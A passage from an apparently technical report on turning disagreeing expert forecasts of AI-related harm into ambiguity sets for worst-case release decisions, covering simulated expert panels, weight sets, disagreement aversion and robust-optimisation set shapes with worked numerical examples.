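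Field concludes that explaining these concepts is the place to start. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and about ten of them were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme. The safety researchers were less familiar than the other groups with some technical machine learning concepts, so both sides had gaps in their knowledge.

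Agreement scores can't supply the probabilities for an ambiguity set, but Field's clusters suggest a way to build one. Suppose all five of the developer's experts accepted that p is 0.1% if AI remains a tool and 20% if it becomes an agent. An expert who gave the agent view a 10% chance would then answer 2.1%, and one who gave it a 50% chance would answer 10.05%. The experts would disagree only about how likely AI is to become an agent, so the set could be built from a range of probabilities for that. The developer would also know to look for evidence on that question. If the panel were recruited entirely from one cluster, the set would be narrow because of how the experts were chosen.

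### Language models as simulated experts

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models instead. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used a language model to simulate all the experts on a Delphi panel, each with a different background.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on known success rates from three cybersecurity benchmarks, which record how often various AI agents succeed at a set of tasks. They hid one rate at a time and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the others. With the two strongest models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was about five percentage points.

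The simulated experts were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they gave as plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. That is a problem for a developer building an ambiguity set, who needs ranges at least as much as best guesses.

Comparisons with human experts suggest the same. Lorenz and Fritz repeated three human studies, including the Cybench pilot, with simulated panels. The simulated and human panels agreed on most questions and differed most on very long-range forecasts and open-ended quantities. In Murray and colleagues' study of nine cyberattacks, simulated experts estimated a lower total risk than human experts and expressed less uncertainty. The gap in estimated risk grew as the tasks got harder. So a set of distributions built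 from simulated experts' estimates would probably be too narrow and, at least for cyberattacks, would put the risk too low.

Shared errors make this worse. If each panellist's error has a shared part and an individual part, the spread of the answers reflects only the individual part, because a shared error moves all the answers together.

If five panellists have no shared error and each is equally likely to be too high or too low, the truth falls outside the range of their estimates only when all five err in the same direction, which happens one time in 16. If the shared and individual parts of their errors are typically the same size and follow the same bell curve, this happens one time in three. If the shared part is typically twice as large, it happens about 58% of the time. Adding panellists helps, but slowly. With 20 panellists and equal parts, the truth still falls outside the range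 about one time in 10, compared with almost never if their errors were independent.

Five characters played by one model all rely on the same training data, and describing a character's career adds little knowledge of the world, so most of their error could easily be shared. Using models from several companies should help somewhat, although those models are trained on much of the same text.

Members of a human panel can also all err in the same direction, and the range of their answers would not show it. In the worm study, the median expert expected AI to provide elite exploits by 2031 and the median superforecaster by 2029. Halstead and Righetti think both dates now look too late, because Anthropic's Mythos model turned out to be so much better at developing exploits.

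Simulated experts could still help a developer test questions cheaply before interviewing anyone. In one comparison, their answers about a ransomware attack differed systematically from a human panel's. Lorenz and Fritz read the simulated experts' reasons and traced the difference to an ambiguity about what the probability was conditional on. With clearer instructions, the simulated estimates became consistent.

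If the ambiguity set is the range from the lowest answer to the highest, it can get narrower when simulated answers replace the human ones, but not when they are added to them. Suppose simulated experts put p between 1% and 3%. Adding their answers to the five human ones leaves the range unchanged, so the developer still holds the model back. If the developer used only the simulated answers, it would release the model with safeguards.

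### Which differences are real disagreements

The definition of harm alone can greatly change an expert's answer, and much of the difference between the figures in these studies does not reflect different beliefs about the world. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% probability by 2050, about 30 times the figure for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters thought the larger catastrophe less likely than the experts did, but they gave the smaller event 70%, so they were not consistently more optimistic.

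The time span matters nearly as much. The median expert's probability of the larger catastrophe rises from 0.3% by 2030 to 5% by 2100. A constant risk of about 0.07% a year would closely match the experts' answers, giving 0.3% by the end of 2030, 1.7% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. So two people who answered 0.3% and 5% might agree completely about the risk but have different dates in mind.

Experts may also measure harm against different baselines. One participant in the Delphi study asked whether to count all the harm connected with an AI system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The participant gave the example of a medical formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so fewer of them get transplants. The number of deaths caused by the formula depends on what doctors would have used instead.

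This difference can change a decision. In a separate survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in biology or biosecurity put the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. If these were the figures in the release example, the developer would release with safeguards at p = 1.5%. But if 0.3 percentage points of that risk exist whatever the developer does, only the other 1.2 points depend on the release. That is below the 1.4% threshold, so the developer would release without safeguards.

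Assumptions about policy are harder to sort out. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of pragmatic mitigations short, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. If one expert pictured voluntary testing and another strict licensing, they were answering different questions. The same problem arises if they pictured different safeguards by the developer.

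Disagreement about what other people will do belongs in the ambiguity set, because the developer doesn't control their actions. For example, some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, and others didn't. This disagreement is factual, even though it concerns governments. Disagreement about how fast AI will progress also belongs in the set, unless respondents were asked to assume the same speed.

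Resolving these differences could change the worst-case choice in the release example. Suppose expert 5's 20% covered 25 years, while the other four experts' answers covered five. At a constant yearly risk, 20% over 25 years is about 4.4% over five. Expert 4's 5% is then the highest answer on the panel, so the developer releases with safeguards instead of holding back.

The developer should ask expert 5 before making this correction, since the expert may think that most of the danger comes in the first few years. The developer should also check the low answers. Expert 1, who answered 0.1%, might have assumed that the developer will add safeguards or that a government will step in. A developer who wants to release has a motive to look for misunderstandings only in the highest answer.

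## Turning several experts' answers into one set

Once the developer has cleared up any misunderstandings, it has to turn the remaining answers into an ambiguity set. The simplest choice is the *convex hull*, which contains every weighted average of the experts' distributions. In the release example, this set is the range from 0.1% to 20%.

Crès and colleagues point out a defect in the convex hull. It depends only on the outermost answers, however many experts disagree with them. If nine experts put the probability of an event at 0.4 and one puts it at 0.1, the hull runs from 0.1 to 0.4, and it would be the same if nine said 0.1 and one said 0.4.

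The linear pool has the opposite fault, since it includes every expert's answer but doesn't show how much the experts disagree. Most methods in this section are attempts at a compromise between the two.

### Weight sets

Crès and colleagues suggest restricting the weights without fixing them. The developer chooses a *weight set*, which is the collection of expert weightings it is willing to consider, and forms every average that those weightings allow:

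ambiguity set = all distributions w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ with (w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) in the weight set

Here Pᵢ is expert i's distribution and wᵢ is that expert's weight. A weight set containing a single weighting gives the linear pool, and one containing every possible weighting gives the convex hull. The table shows some weight sets between these two for the five-expert panel.

| Weight set | Highest p | Worst-case loss with safeguards | Worst-case choice |
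|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights only | 5.62% | 26.9 | Safeguards |
| Expert 5 has at most 10% | 6.5% | 29.5 | Safeguards |
| Nobody has more than 35% | 9.35% | 38.1 | Safeguards |
| Nobody has more than 40% | 10.4% | 41.2 | Hold back |
| Any weights | 20% | 70 | Hold back |

The choice depends mainly on how much weight expert 5 can have. If the other weights are unrestricted, the worst case gives expert 4 all the remaining weight, and the developer holds back once expert 5's limit exceeds a third. If the other four experts must share the remainder equally, the developer holds back once the limit exceeds about 44%. So the developer needs to decide whether expert 5 could deserve roughly 35% to 45% of the total weight, which is easier than choosing a precise weight.

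A weight set also lets the developer use the judgement that expert 5 has only a 2% chance of being right, by limiting expert 5's weight to 2%. The highest p is then 5.3%.

The same method works when the experts give ranges instead of single probabilities. The developer then averages every combination of one distribution from each expert's set, using every weighting in the weight set. Crès and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a much simpler calculation:

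worst-case expected loss of action a = maximum over all weightings of [sum over all experts i of wᵢ × expert i's own worst-case expected loss for a]

Suppose the tops of the five experts' ranges are 0.5%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. Their worst-case losses from releasing with safeguards are then 11.5, 16, 25, 40 and 100. With equal weights the average is 38.5, so the developer releases with safeguards, but by a small margin. The experts could have reported only those five losses, without their ranges. That wouldn't be enough for minimax regret, which compares actions under the same distribution, so the developer would need each expert's whole range.

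### The agreement condition behind the rule

Respecting the experts' unanimous judgements is enough to justify a weighted average when every expert has a single probability distribution and the developer minimises expected loss. Crès and colleagues show that this isn't enough when the experts and the decision maker all use the worst-case rule.

Their counterexample has two states. One expert thinks state 1 has a probability of at least 1/2, and the other thinks it has a probability of at most 1/2. The decision maker could adopt the only probability that both allow, exactly 1/2, without going against a unanimous judgement. She would then have no doubt about the probability, although both experts were unsure of it and disagreed with each other. Crès and colleagues find her confidence poorly justified.

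They exclude such cases with a stronger condition, *expert uncertainty aversion*. If every expert values an action at least as highly as the average of that expert's values for two other actions, then the decision maker must value it at least as highly as the average of the decision maker's own values for those two. The same applies to weighted averages of the values of any number of actions.

The decision maker in the counterexample breaks this condition. In the worst case, the first expert gives a bet on state 1 a 50% chance of winning and a bet on state 2 no chance, for an average of 25%. The second expert reverses these figures, so the average is the same. Both experts therefore consider a known 25% chance as good as the average of the two bets. The decision maker gives each bet a 50% chance, so she considers the known 25% chance worse than the average.

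The main theorem is that expert uncertainty aversion holds if and only if the decision maker's choices fit the formula above for some closed, convex weight set. That set need not be unique. For example, if all the experts agree, every weight set gives the same result.

Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, derives a unique weight set by considering methods that turn any answers the panel might give into an ambiguity set, whereas Crès and colleagues consider a single collection of answers. Hill requires the method to satisfy ordinary unanimity and to make the decision maker's value for an action depend only on the experts' values for that action. Together, these conditions imply the weight-set rule, with the same weight set whatever the experts answer.

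A developer that waits for the answers and then discards the most extreme one is letting the weights depend on the answers, so it violates one of Hill's conditions. If it thinks expert 5 deserves little weight, it should have a reason that doesn't depend on the 20%.

Hill's theorem applies only when there are at least three states, and the release example has two. With two states, the developer could always give half the weight to the highest answer and half to the lowest, whoever gave them, and still satisfy both conditions. In the release example this gives 10.05%, so the developer holds back. Most realistic problems have more than two states. For instance, Saeri and colleagues used five levels of harm.

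These results assume that the experts and the decision maker agree on how bad each outcome is, which a government can't assume about its citizens. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), Alon and Gayer allow each person to have their own probabilities and their own scale of value, while society follows the worst-case rule. They show that two unanimity conditions hold exactly when society averages people's values and uses only weighted averages of their probabilities, so that it considers no probabilities outside the range of theirs.

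No weight set can produce a probability above the experts' highest answer or below their lowest, which can be a weakness when nobody understands the subject well. If all five experts had said 5% because they had read the same mistaken paper, every weight set would still give exactly 5%. A developer who worries about shared errors has to widen the experts' individual ranges first or use a different kind of set.

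### Staying close to equal weights

A developer with no record of the experts' past accuracy may want to start from equal weights and ask how far it could reasonably move from them. Athanassoglou, Bosetti and de Maere d'Aertrycke (2012), in *Ambiguous Aggregation of Expert Opinions*, build a weight set this way. With N experts, it contains every weighting for which

(w₁ − 1/N)² + (w₂ − 1/N)² + … + (w_N − 1/N)² ≤ b

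The weights must also be non-negative and add up to one. The number b limits their squared distance from equal weighting. With b = 0, the developer uses the linear pool. With b = (N − 1)/N, which is 0.8 for five experts, every weighting is allowed and the ambiguity set is the convex hull.

Few people have an opinion about squared distances, but b also fixes the most weight that any one expert can have:

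highest weight for one expert = 1/N + √(b × (N − 1)/N), up to a maximum of 1

With b = 0.1, one expert can have a weight of at most 48% on a panel of five and 40% on a panel of ten. A developer can therefore choose the highest acceptable weight and calculate b from it.

This weight set fixes the problem in the nine-to-one example. With b = 0.07, nine answers of 0.4 and one of 0.1 give a range from about 0.29 to 0.40. Nine answers of 0.1 and one of 0.4 give 0.10 to about 0.21, so the two ranges no longer overlap.

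Athanassoglou and colleagues also derive an exact formula for the worst case. The worst weighting moves weight towards the experts who expect large losses and away from those who expect small ones, in proportion to how far each is from the average. For small b this gives

worst-case expected loss = average expected loss + √b × D

where D is the square root of the sum of squared differences between each expert's expected loss and the average. For releasing with safeguards, the average is 26.86 and D is about 49.5. Holding back has a D of zero because every expert agrees that it costs 40. The formula holds until somebody's weight reaches zero, which happens to expert 1 at a b of about 0.36. Beyond that point, experts drop out one after another, starting with the least worried, until only expert 5 is left.

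| b | Highest weight for one expert | Highest p | Worst-case loss with safeguards | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5.62% | 26.9 | Safeguards |
| 0.02 | 33% | 7.95% | 33.9 | Safeguards |
| 0.05 | 40% | 9.31% | 37.9 | Safeguards |
| 0.1 | 48% | 10.84% | 42.5 | Hold back |
| 0.8 | 100% | 20% | 70 | Hold back |

The switch comes when b is about 0.07. The worst weighting then gives expert 5 about 43% of the weight and experts 1 to 4 about 11%, 13%, 14% and 19%. The formula for the highest weight gives 44%, but reaching that would require the other four to share the rest equally, which would give expert 4 less. Because the worst-case loss depends on the square root of b, the first small steps away from equal weights raise it most. Increasing b from 0 to 0.02 adds 7 to the loss, while increasing it from 0.05 to 0.07 adds only 2.

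A developer should choose b separately for each panel, because the highest weight one expert can have falls only towards √b as the panel grows. On a panel of 100 with b = 0.07, one expert can still have 27% of the weight. If 99 experts say 0.1% and one says 20%, the linear pool favours plain release, but the worst-case rule selects safeguards because of that one answer. Limiting each expert to twice an equal share on this panel would require a b of about 0.0001.

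The full model scores an action by alpha-maxmin, a weighted average of its worst and best cases over the weight set, with weight α on the worst case. With α = 1, only the worst case counts, and the developer holds back once b passes 0.07. With α = 0.75, it holds back only when b passes about 0.21, where the worst-case weighting gives expert 5 about 60% of the weight. With α = 0.5 and b below about 0.05, the best and worst cases are equally far from the average and cancel out, so the developer might as well use the linear pool.

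The model also lets the experts' probabilities depend on the action, which standard theories of choice under ambiguity don't allow. A developer needs this if safeguards make harm less likely as well as less damaging.

### From a survey to a decision about solar research

Athanassoglou and colleagues applied their model to the question of how much the European Union should spend on solar energy research. They used the ICARUS survey, which in 2010 and 2011 asked 16 leading European experts what solar electricity would cost in 2030. The experts answered for three levels of public spending: the current level of about $165 million every five years, 50% more, and double. The 14 who gave coherent answers each supplied a few points on a probability distribution for each budget, and the analysts filled in the rest with straight lines between the points.

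For each possible cost, the analysts then used an economic model of energy and climate to estimate how much better off Europe would be up to 2100 than if solar power never became competitive. To get the payoff, they subtracted the cost of the research, which they valued at four times the money spent because the funds could have supported other research. They left out benefits to the rest of the world and assumed no climate policy. Both choices make solar research look less valuable.

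| Research budget | Equal weights | Worst case, any weights | Best case, any weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current level | $1.4 billion | −$3.7 billion | $22.7 billion |
| 50% more | $7.8 billion | −$5.5 billion | $33.3 billion |
| Double | about $20 billion | −$7.4 billion | $70.9 billion |

Doubling the budget was the best choice for almost every combination of b and α. Keeping the current budget was best only when both were very high, and the middle option was never best.

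The losses in the worst-case column show why the convex hull leads to the opposite choice. They are in the ratio 1 to 1.5 to 2, the same as the budgets, which suggests that at every level of spending at least one expert expected practically no benefit. By that expert's forecast, Europe would lose the whole cost of the research. A decision maker who gives that expert all the weight will always prefer to spend less. The release example has the same structure, with holding back in place of the small budget.

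The doubled budget produced the most variation in expected payoff between experts, even though their cost distributions were closest together for it. The payoff rises steeply once solar electricity costs less than about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and this budget, the largest, had the most effect on the chance of getting there. Small disagreements about that chance therefore changed the expected payoff by billions. An analyst who wants to know how much a disagreement matters should measure it in expected losses, as D does, rather than in probabilities.

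The study's main gap is that it runs all 14 experts' answers through one economic model. Experts could also disagree about the benefits of cheap solar power, but the ambiguity set doesn't include that disagreement.

There seems to be no comparable study for AI, in which researchers question experts and then use their answers to make a worst-case choice. Saeri and colleagues come closest on questioning experts, but a regulator using their data would still need losses, a cost for the mitigations and a weight set. Murray and colleagues' method estimates risk but doesn't include a rule for choosing an action. The solar study's task was easier because its experts were forecasting a price that people would eventually observe.

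### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Every method so far respects unanimity. If all the experts think one action is at least as good as another, so does the decision maker. *Disagreement Aversion* (Bommier, Fabre and colleagues, 2022) argues that respecting unanimity can be a mistake, even when everybody has the same goals.

In their example, the head of a company is considering a project that could gain 10, gain nothing or lose 10. One expert is certain that it will gain nothing. The other is certain that it will gain or lose 10, with equal chances. Both put the expected return at zero, the same as doing nothing. Every weighted average of their distributions also gives zero, so no set of weights could make her prefer to stay out. But the experts agree on that number only by coincidence. She might reasonably conclude that nobody understands the project and turn it down.

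Bommier and colleagues call a preference for avoiding such projects *disagreement aversion*. If every expert thinks an action is no better than some guaranteed result, but they disagree about how likely the action's outcomes are, a disagreement-averse decision maker strictly prefers the guaranteed result. Bommier and colleagues prove that nobody can both be disagreement-averse and always respect unanimity, given a standard way of evaluating actions whose risks the experts agree on.

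Their alternative treats each action separately. For every possible result, the decision maker takes each expert's probability that the action will do at least that well and combines these probabilities cautiously. Suppose she considers any weights between 1/4 and 3/4 and uses the lowest weighted average they allow. One expert gives the project a 100% chance of at least breaking even and the other gives it 50%, so she uses 62.5%. They give it a 0% and a 50% chance of gaining 10, so she uses 12.5%. The project's expected return is then −2.5, and she turns it down.

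The difference can't arise in the release example as it stands, because with only two possible states, experts who agree on an action's expected loss must also agree on the probability of harm. So suppose there is a third state, moderate harm, in which releasing with safeguards has a loss of 60. One expert puts serious harm at 6% and rules out moderate harm, while another puts moderate harm at 36% and rules out serious harm. Both calculate an expected loss of 28 for releasing with safeguards, well below the 40 for holding back.

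With any weight set, the developer releases with safeguards. The most cautious version of Bommier and colleagues' rule takes the higher probability at each level of loss: 36% for a loss of at least 60, and 6% for a loss of at least 310. The expected loss is then

10 + 50 × 0.36 + 250 × 0.06 = 43

and the developer holds back, against the advice of both experts.

Whether this is sensible depends on why the experts disagree. If each has noticed a real danger that the other missed, both dangers exist and 43 is a better figure than 28. If one of them is right, the true expected loss is 28 whichever one it is, and the developer would give up 12 without any benefit. Bommier and colleagues similarly find unanimity natural when the decision maker is sure that one expert is right, and disagreement aversion natural when most likely none of them is. A panel on AI risk is probably closer to the second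 case, but the developer can still ask each expert about the danger the other describes before overruling them both.

Bommier and colleagues keep a weaker form of unanimity. If every expert thinks one action is at least as likely as another to reach any given level of result, the decision maker must agree. They also report a practical advantage over rules that calculate each expert's expected value and then combine those values. Under such rules, greater aversion to ambiguity can lead to less caution when the experts can't be clearly ranked from most optimistic to most pessimistic. In one of their examples it leads to less effort against climate change, and in another to lower savings. Under their rule, greater disagreement aversion always leads to choices with less variable results.

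### Vague experts and conflicting experts

A developer may also want to distinguish a panel whose members contradict each other from one whose members are all equally vague. Gajdos and Vergnaud, whose ski-resort example introduced this contrast, build a two-expert rule that has separate settings for contradiction and vagueness.

In the simplest version, the decision maker first shrinks each expert's range towards its centre, keeping a share θ that measures aversion to imprecision. The decision maker then combines the two experts with a weight set centred on equal weights. A second number, δ, measures aversion to conflict: with δ = 0 only equal weights count, and with δ = 1 any weights do. (Gajdos and Vergnaud also use the term "disagreement aversion", but they mean a dislike of experts valuing an action differently. Their rule respects unanimity and would accept the project in the last example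 as readily as doing nothing.)

Suppose two experts advise the developer. On one panel, they answer 1% and 15%. On another, both answer "between 1% and 15%". The worst probabilities are

conflicting experts: 8% + 7% × δ

vague experts: 8% + 7% × θ

A developer with δ = 0.5 and θ = 0.2 gets 11.5% from the conflicting panel and holds back, but gets 9.4% from the vague panel and releases with safeguards.

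No method that first merges the answers into one set and then applies a rule to that set can consistently reproduce this pattern. The clearest case compares a panel where one expert says 0% and the other says 100% with a panel where both say "between 0% and 100%". The second panel's range already includes every probability, so any set the analyst makes from the first panel's answers can't be larger, and a cautious decision maker can't like it less. Gajdos and Vergnaud conclude that panels should pass on their divergent opinions and not only a merged summary.

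The experiments with actuaries show that people dislike conflict more than vagueness, but it is less clear that the developer should. One could argue that the developer should dislike vagueness more, since conflicting experts have at least given precise answers that somebody can check, and their disagreement suggests what to investigate. The rule also allows for this preference, with θ larger than δ.

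Gajdos and Vergnaud assume that the decision maker learns nothing about the experts' reliability from their answers. This assumption is reasonable for a standing committee that has advised on many questions, but harder to accept for a new panel on AI, where the developer may know little about an expert beyond their answer of 0.1% or 20%.

### Learning whom to trust

If the same sources make many forecasts, the developer can learn the weights from experience. *Optimization with Multi-sourced Information and Unknown Reliability* (Guo, Jiang and Shen, 2025) gives each source a weight called trust. It averages the sources' forecasts, corrected for past errors, into one reference distribution and builds an ambiguity set around it.

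In their small example, two sources forecast demand for a product. The first was too high by 1 on both past occasions, so its new forecast of 6 becomes 5. The second was once too low by 2 and once too high by 1, so its new forecast of 9 becomes either 11 or 8. With trust of 0.6 in the first source and 0.4 in the second, the reference distribution gives 5 a probability of 0.6, and 8 and 11 a probability of 0.2 each.

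Actual demand then turns out to be 8. The first source's original forecast missed by 2 and the second's by 1. One of the updating rules shrinks the trust in each source exponentially with the size of its error, then rescales the results to add up to one. Trust in the first source falls from 0.6 to about 0.48, and trust in the second rises to about 0.52. Guo and colleagues prove that if one source's expected error is always smaller than the others' by at least some fixed amount, trust in it eventually approaches 1.

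The method suits forecasts of weather and product demand. It needs repeated events with known outcomes, and it assumes that each source's accuracy stays constant. Forecasts of serious harm from a new kind of model meet neither condition. Using smaller questions to update trust in the sources would have the same weakness as using them to test experts in Cooke's method.

Guo and colleagues' trust-weighting settles on one weighting and then allows for error in the resulting average. It can therefore include probabilities that no expert gave, which helps if the experts share an error. Crès and colleagues' weight-set rule leaves the weighting open and shows the developer which expert's probabilities produce the worst case.

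### Different experts for different questions

A single weight for each expert is a crude measure of expertise, because people know more about some things than others. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, gives the example of two members of a central bank committee considering a rise in interest rates. Laura specialises in the labour market and Ray in real estate.

| Probability that the rise does little damage to | Laura | Ray |
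|---|---|---|
| The labour market | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Real estate | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Any linear pool gives a probability of 0.09 that both markets suffer little damage, because Laura and Ray agree on that number. But each arrives at it by being pessimistic only about the market that the other knows better. If the committee believed each of them about their own field, it would put the probability of little damage at 0.9 for each market, and the probability of little damage to both would have to be at least 0.8.

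A panel on AI risk could easily have the same problem. Serious harm might require both a capable enough model and attackers willing to use it. A specialist in testing models and a specialist in criminal groups could give the same low probability of harm, the first doubting that attackers are willing and the second doubting that the model is capable enough.

Hill's solution is to combine the experts' confidence as well as their probabilities. Each expert has a series of ranges, from narrow ones held with little confidence to wide ones held with a lot. Suppose expert 4 would say "4% to 6%" with low confidence and "1% to 12%" with high confidence, while expert 5 would say "15% to 25%" and "8% to 40%". Their narrow ranges don't overlap, but their wide ones do, between 8% and 12%. Hill treats such an overlap as a consensus that the experts reach by setting aside their less confident opinions.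 A formula combines the experts' individual confidence levels into a level for the group. For each group level, the group's set contains every overlap that the experts can reach at that level or below.

An expert's ranges can widen slowly on familiar questions and quickly on unfamiliar ones, so each person has more influence where they know more. Suppose the committee gives the specialist in each field three times the other member's weight, and gives very little weight to what either says about the two markets together. Each market then gets a probability of 0.7, and the probability for both rises from 0.09 to 0.4.

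The linear pool is a special case. Suppose each of the five experts on the release panel loses confidence in proportion to the squared distance between p and their answer, at the same rate for all five, and the developer averages their levels of confidence. The group's narrowest set is then the linear pool's single value, 5.62%. Higher levels of confidence widen the set equally in both directions, and it can extend above 20%, which no weight set allows.

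In Hill's theory, the importance of a decision determines how much confidence it requires, and therefore which set the decision maker applies the worst-case rule to. A developer could use a narrow range when deciding whether to give the model to fifty trusted testers and a much wider one when deciding whether to release it to everybody. In the release example, the developer would hold back once the required confidence widened the range to about 4.4 percentage points on either side of 5.62%. The scale that connects importance to confidence reflects the developer's own caution, so the experts can't provide it.

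## Shapes of the set and how the worst case is found

With only two outcomes, as in the release example, every closed convex ambiguity set is a range of values for p, so its shape can't matter.

With three or more outcomes, the shape of the set can change which action is chosen. Suppose the developer distinguishes between no harm, moderate harm and catastrophe, and has to choose between two safety measures. Measure A prevents most of the damage from moderate harm but does little about a catastrophe. Measure B prevents less of the damage from moderate harm but limits the damage from a catastrophe. The reference distribution is the developer's best guess at the probabilities of these outcomes.

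| Outcome | Reference probability | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0.90 | 5 | 5 |
| Moderate harm | 0.09 | 20 | 100 |
| Catastrophe | 0.01 | 1000 | 300 |

Under the reference distribution, the expected losses are 16.3 for A and 16.5 for B, so A is very slightly better.

Now suppose the experts put the probability of moderate harm between 0.04 and 0.20 and the probability of catastrophe between 0.005 and 0.015. For both measures, the worst distribution puts both kinds of harm at their upper limits, which leaves 0.785 for no harm:

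worst case for A = 0.785 × 5 + 0.20 × 20 + 0.015 × 1000 ≈ 22.9

worst case for B = 0.785 × 5 + 0.20 × 100 + 0.015 × 300 ≈ 28.4

The developer chooses A. But suppose the developer instead allows a 2% chance that the reference distribution is completely wrong. The worst case then puts this 2% on catastrophe:

worst case for A = 0.98 × 16.3 + 0.02 × 1000 ≈ 36.0

worst case for B = 0.98 × 16.5 + 0.02 × 300 ≈ 22.2

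Now the developer chooses B. The intervals allow up to 11.5 percentage points of probability to shift from no harm to harm, compared with about 2 points in the other set. But they cap the probability of catastrophe at 1.5%, while the other set lets it reach almost 3%. Each extra percentage point of catastrophe adds about 10 to the expected loss with A and only about 3 with B. If the experts' upper limit for catastrophe had been above 2.3%, the developer would have chosen B with the intervals too.

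### Limits on probabilities, averages and quantiles

*Probability intervals* suit experts who give a lowest and a highest probability for each outcome. They can also summarise a panel, but they then allow combinations of probabilities that no expert believes. Suppose one expert gives moderate harm 20% and catastrophe 1%, and another gives them 5% and 2%. Intervals from the lowest answer to the highest allow 20% and 2% together, so the worst cases are 27.9 for A and 29.9 for B. Over the convex hull of the two distributions, they are only 25.7 and 27.0.

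*Moment constraints* fix or limit averages, such as the expected damage. They suit experts who are comfortable estimating an average but not the probability of each outcome. An average alone only loosely limits the probability of extreme outcomes. If the experts agree only that a release would cause 50 deaths on average, the probability of 1,000 deaths or more could be as high as 50/1,000, or 5%. The worst distribution has a 95% chance of no deaths and a 5% chance of exactly 1,000.

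If the experts also agree on a standard deviation of 100, then 1,000 deaths is 9.5 standard deviations above the average, and the probability can't exceed about 1/9.5², or 1.1%. These two limits are the Markov and Chebyshev inequalities from introductory statistics, which Kuhn and colleagues treat as worst cases over ambiguity sets. They warn that very different distributions can share the same moments, so a set defined by moments always includes some implausible ones. Another drawback is that few experts have a considered opinion about a standard deviation.

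*Quantile constraints* fix the probability of each band on a scale. They suit the answers collected with Cooke's method and SHELF, such as a 50% chance that damage stays below $1 billion and a 90% chance that it stays below $10 billion. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with General Uncertainty Structure*, Bertsimas, Brugman and colleagues recommend constraints on moments and on the probabilities of regions when experts can supply only coarse summaries.

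Their exact methods require any two regions to be either separate or nested. One expert's quantiles meet this condition, because "below $1 billion" lies inside "below $10 billion". These two regions share an edge at zero, which their version of the framework allows but an earlier one didn't. But two experts' ranges can easily overlap in part, as $1–10 billion and $5–50 billion do. A developer can avoid this problem by dividing the scale into a finite number of bands, since each expert's statement then just limits a sum of band probabilities.

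Experts who answer narrow questions may give the probability of each step towards harm without saying how the steps depend on one another. Kuhn and colleagues call the set of all joint distributions with those probabilities a marginal ambiguity set. In the earlier example of three events, each with a probability of 30%, this set allows any probability of harm from 0 to 30%.

### Adding, deleting or replacing part of a distribution

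A panel may instead give the developer one distribution, such as a linear pool or the consensus from a SHELF workshop. The developer then has to decide how that distribution might be wrong. Three common sets of alternative distributions are each built from this reference distribution, P, and a number ε between 0 and 1.

*Contamination* adds something to the reference. The set contains every distribution of the form

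(1 − ε) × P + ε × R

where R can be any distribution at all. The worst R puts all its probability on the costliest outcome, so

worst-case expected loss = (1 − ε) × expected loss under P + ε × highest possible loss

This is the formula behind the 2% calculation for measures A and B. Chen and colleagues call it the mean-plus-supremum form, and report that ε can be read as the probability that the source of information is unreliable. For the five-expert panel in the release example, contamination is like adding a sixth expert whom the developer never consulted. With ε = 1/6, the sixth expert has the same weight as each of the others. If that expert is certain of harm, the average probability of harm rises from 5.62% to 21.35%.

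*Trimming* deletes part of the reference. The set contains every distribution Q for which

P = (1 − ε) × Q + ε × R

for some R. In other words, the developer removes a share ε of the reference probability and rescales the rest to add up to one. The worst case removes the least costly outcomes, which leaves

worst-case expected loss = average loss over the costliest 1 − ε of cases under P

This average is the conditional value at risk, introduced earlier as a way to be cautious about known probabilities. A developer who trusts P but cares only about the worse outcomes can therefore arrive at the same number as one who cares about all outcomes but suspects that part of P is spurious.

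With ε = 0.02, the developer removes 2% of cases from the no-harm outcome, where both measures have a loss of 5:

A: (16.3 − 0.02 × 5) ÷ 0.98 ≈ 16.5

B: (16.5 − 0.02 × 5) ÷ 0.98 ≈ 16.7

A stays ahead because trimming can't multiply any probability by more than 1/(1 − ε), so the probability of catastrophe rises only from 1% to 1.02%. On the five-expert panel, trimming with ε = 0.2 allows for one expert having misread the question. Dropping expert 1 raises the average to 7%, and the highest probability in the trimming set is just above that.

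*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A total variation ball contains every distribution within a distance ε of the reference. The adversary, as researchers call the imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution, can take ε of probability from the least costly outcomes and move it to the costliest one:

worst-case expected loss = (1 − ε) × average loss over the costliest 1 − ε of cases under P + ε × highest possible loss

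With ε = 0.02, this gives about 36.2 for A and 22.4 for B. Chen and colleagues prove the formula by combining the other two, since the ball allows both deletion and addition. On the panel, the equivalent is replacing an expert. If someone certain of harm replaced expert 1, the average would be 25.6%.

Trimming alone is probably too weak for a new kind of AI risk. It allows for mistakes in what the panel said, but no distribution in the set can give positive probability to an outcome that the reference distribution leaves out. Contamination and total variation allow for such outcomes, but their worst cases depend heavily on the highest possible loss. If losses have no upper limit, both formulas give an infinite worst case, a problem the next section addresses.

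### Divergence balls and Wasserstein balls

A *divergence* measures how different two distributions are by comparing the probabilities they give to each outcome. Two common ones are

Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P = sum over all outcomes s of Q(s) × ln(Q(s)/P(s))

chi-squared divergence of Q from P = sum over all outcomes s of (Q(s) − P(s))² ÷ P(s)

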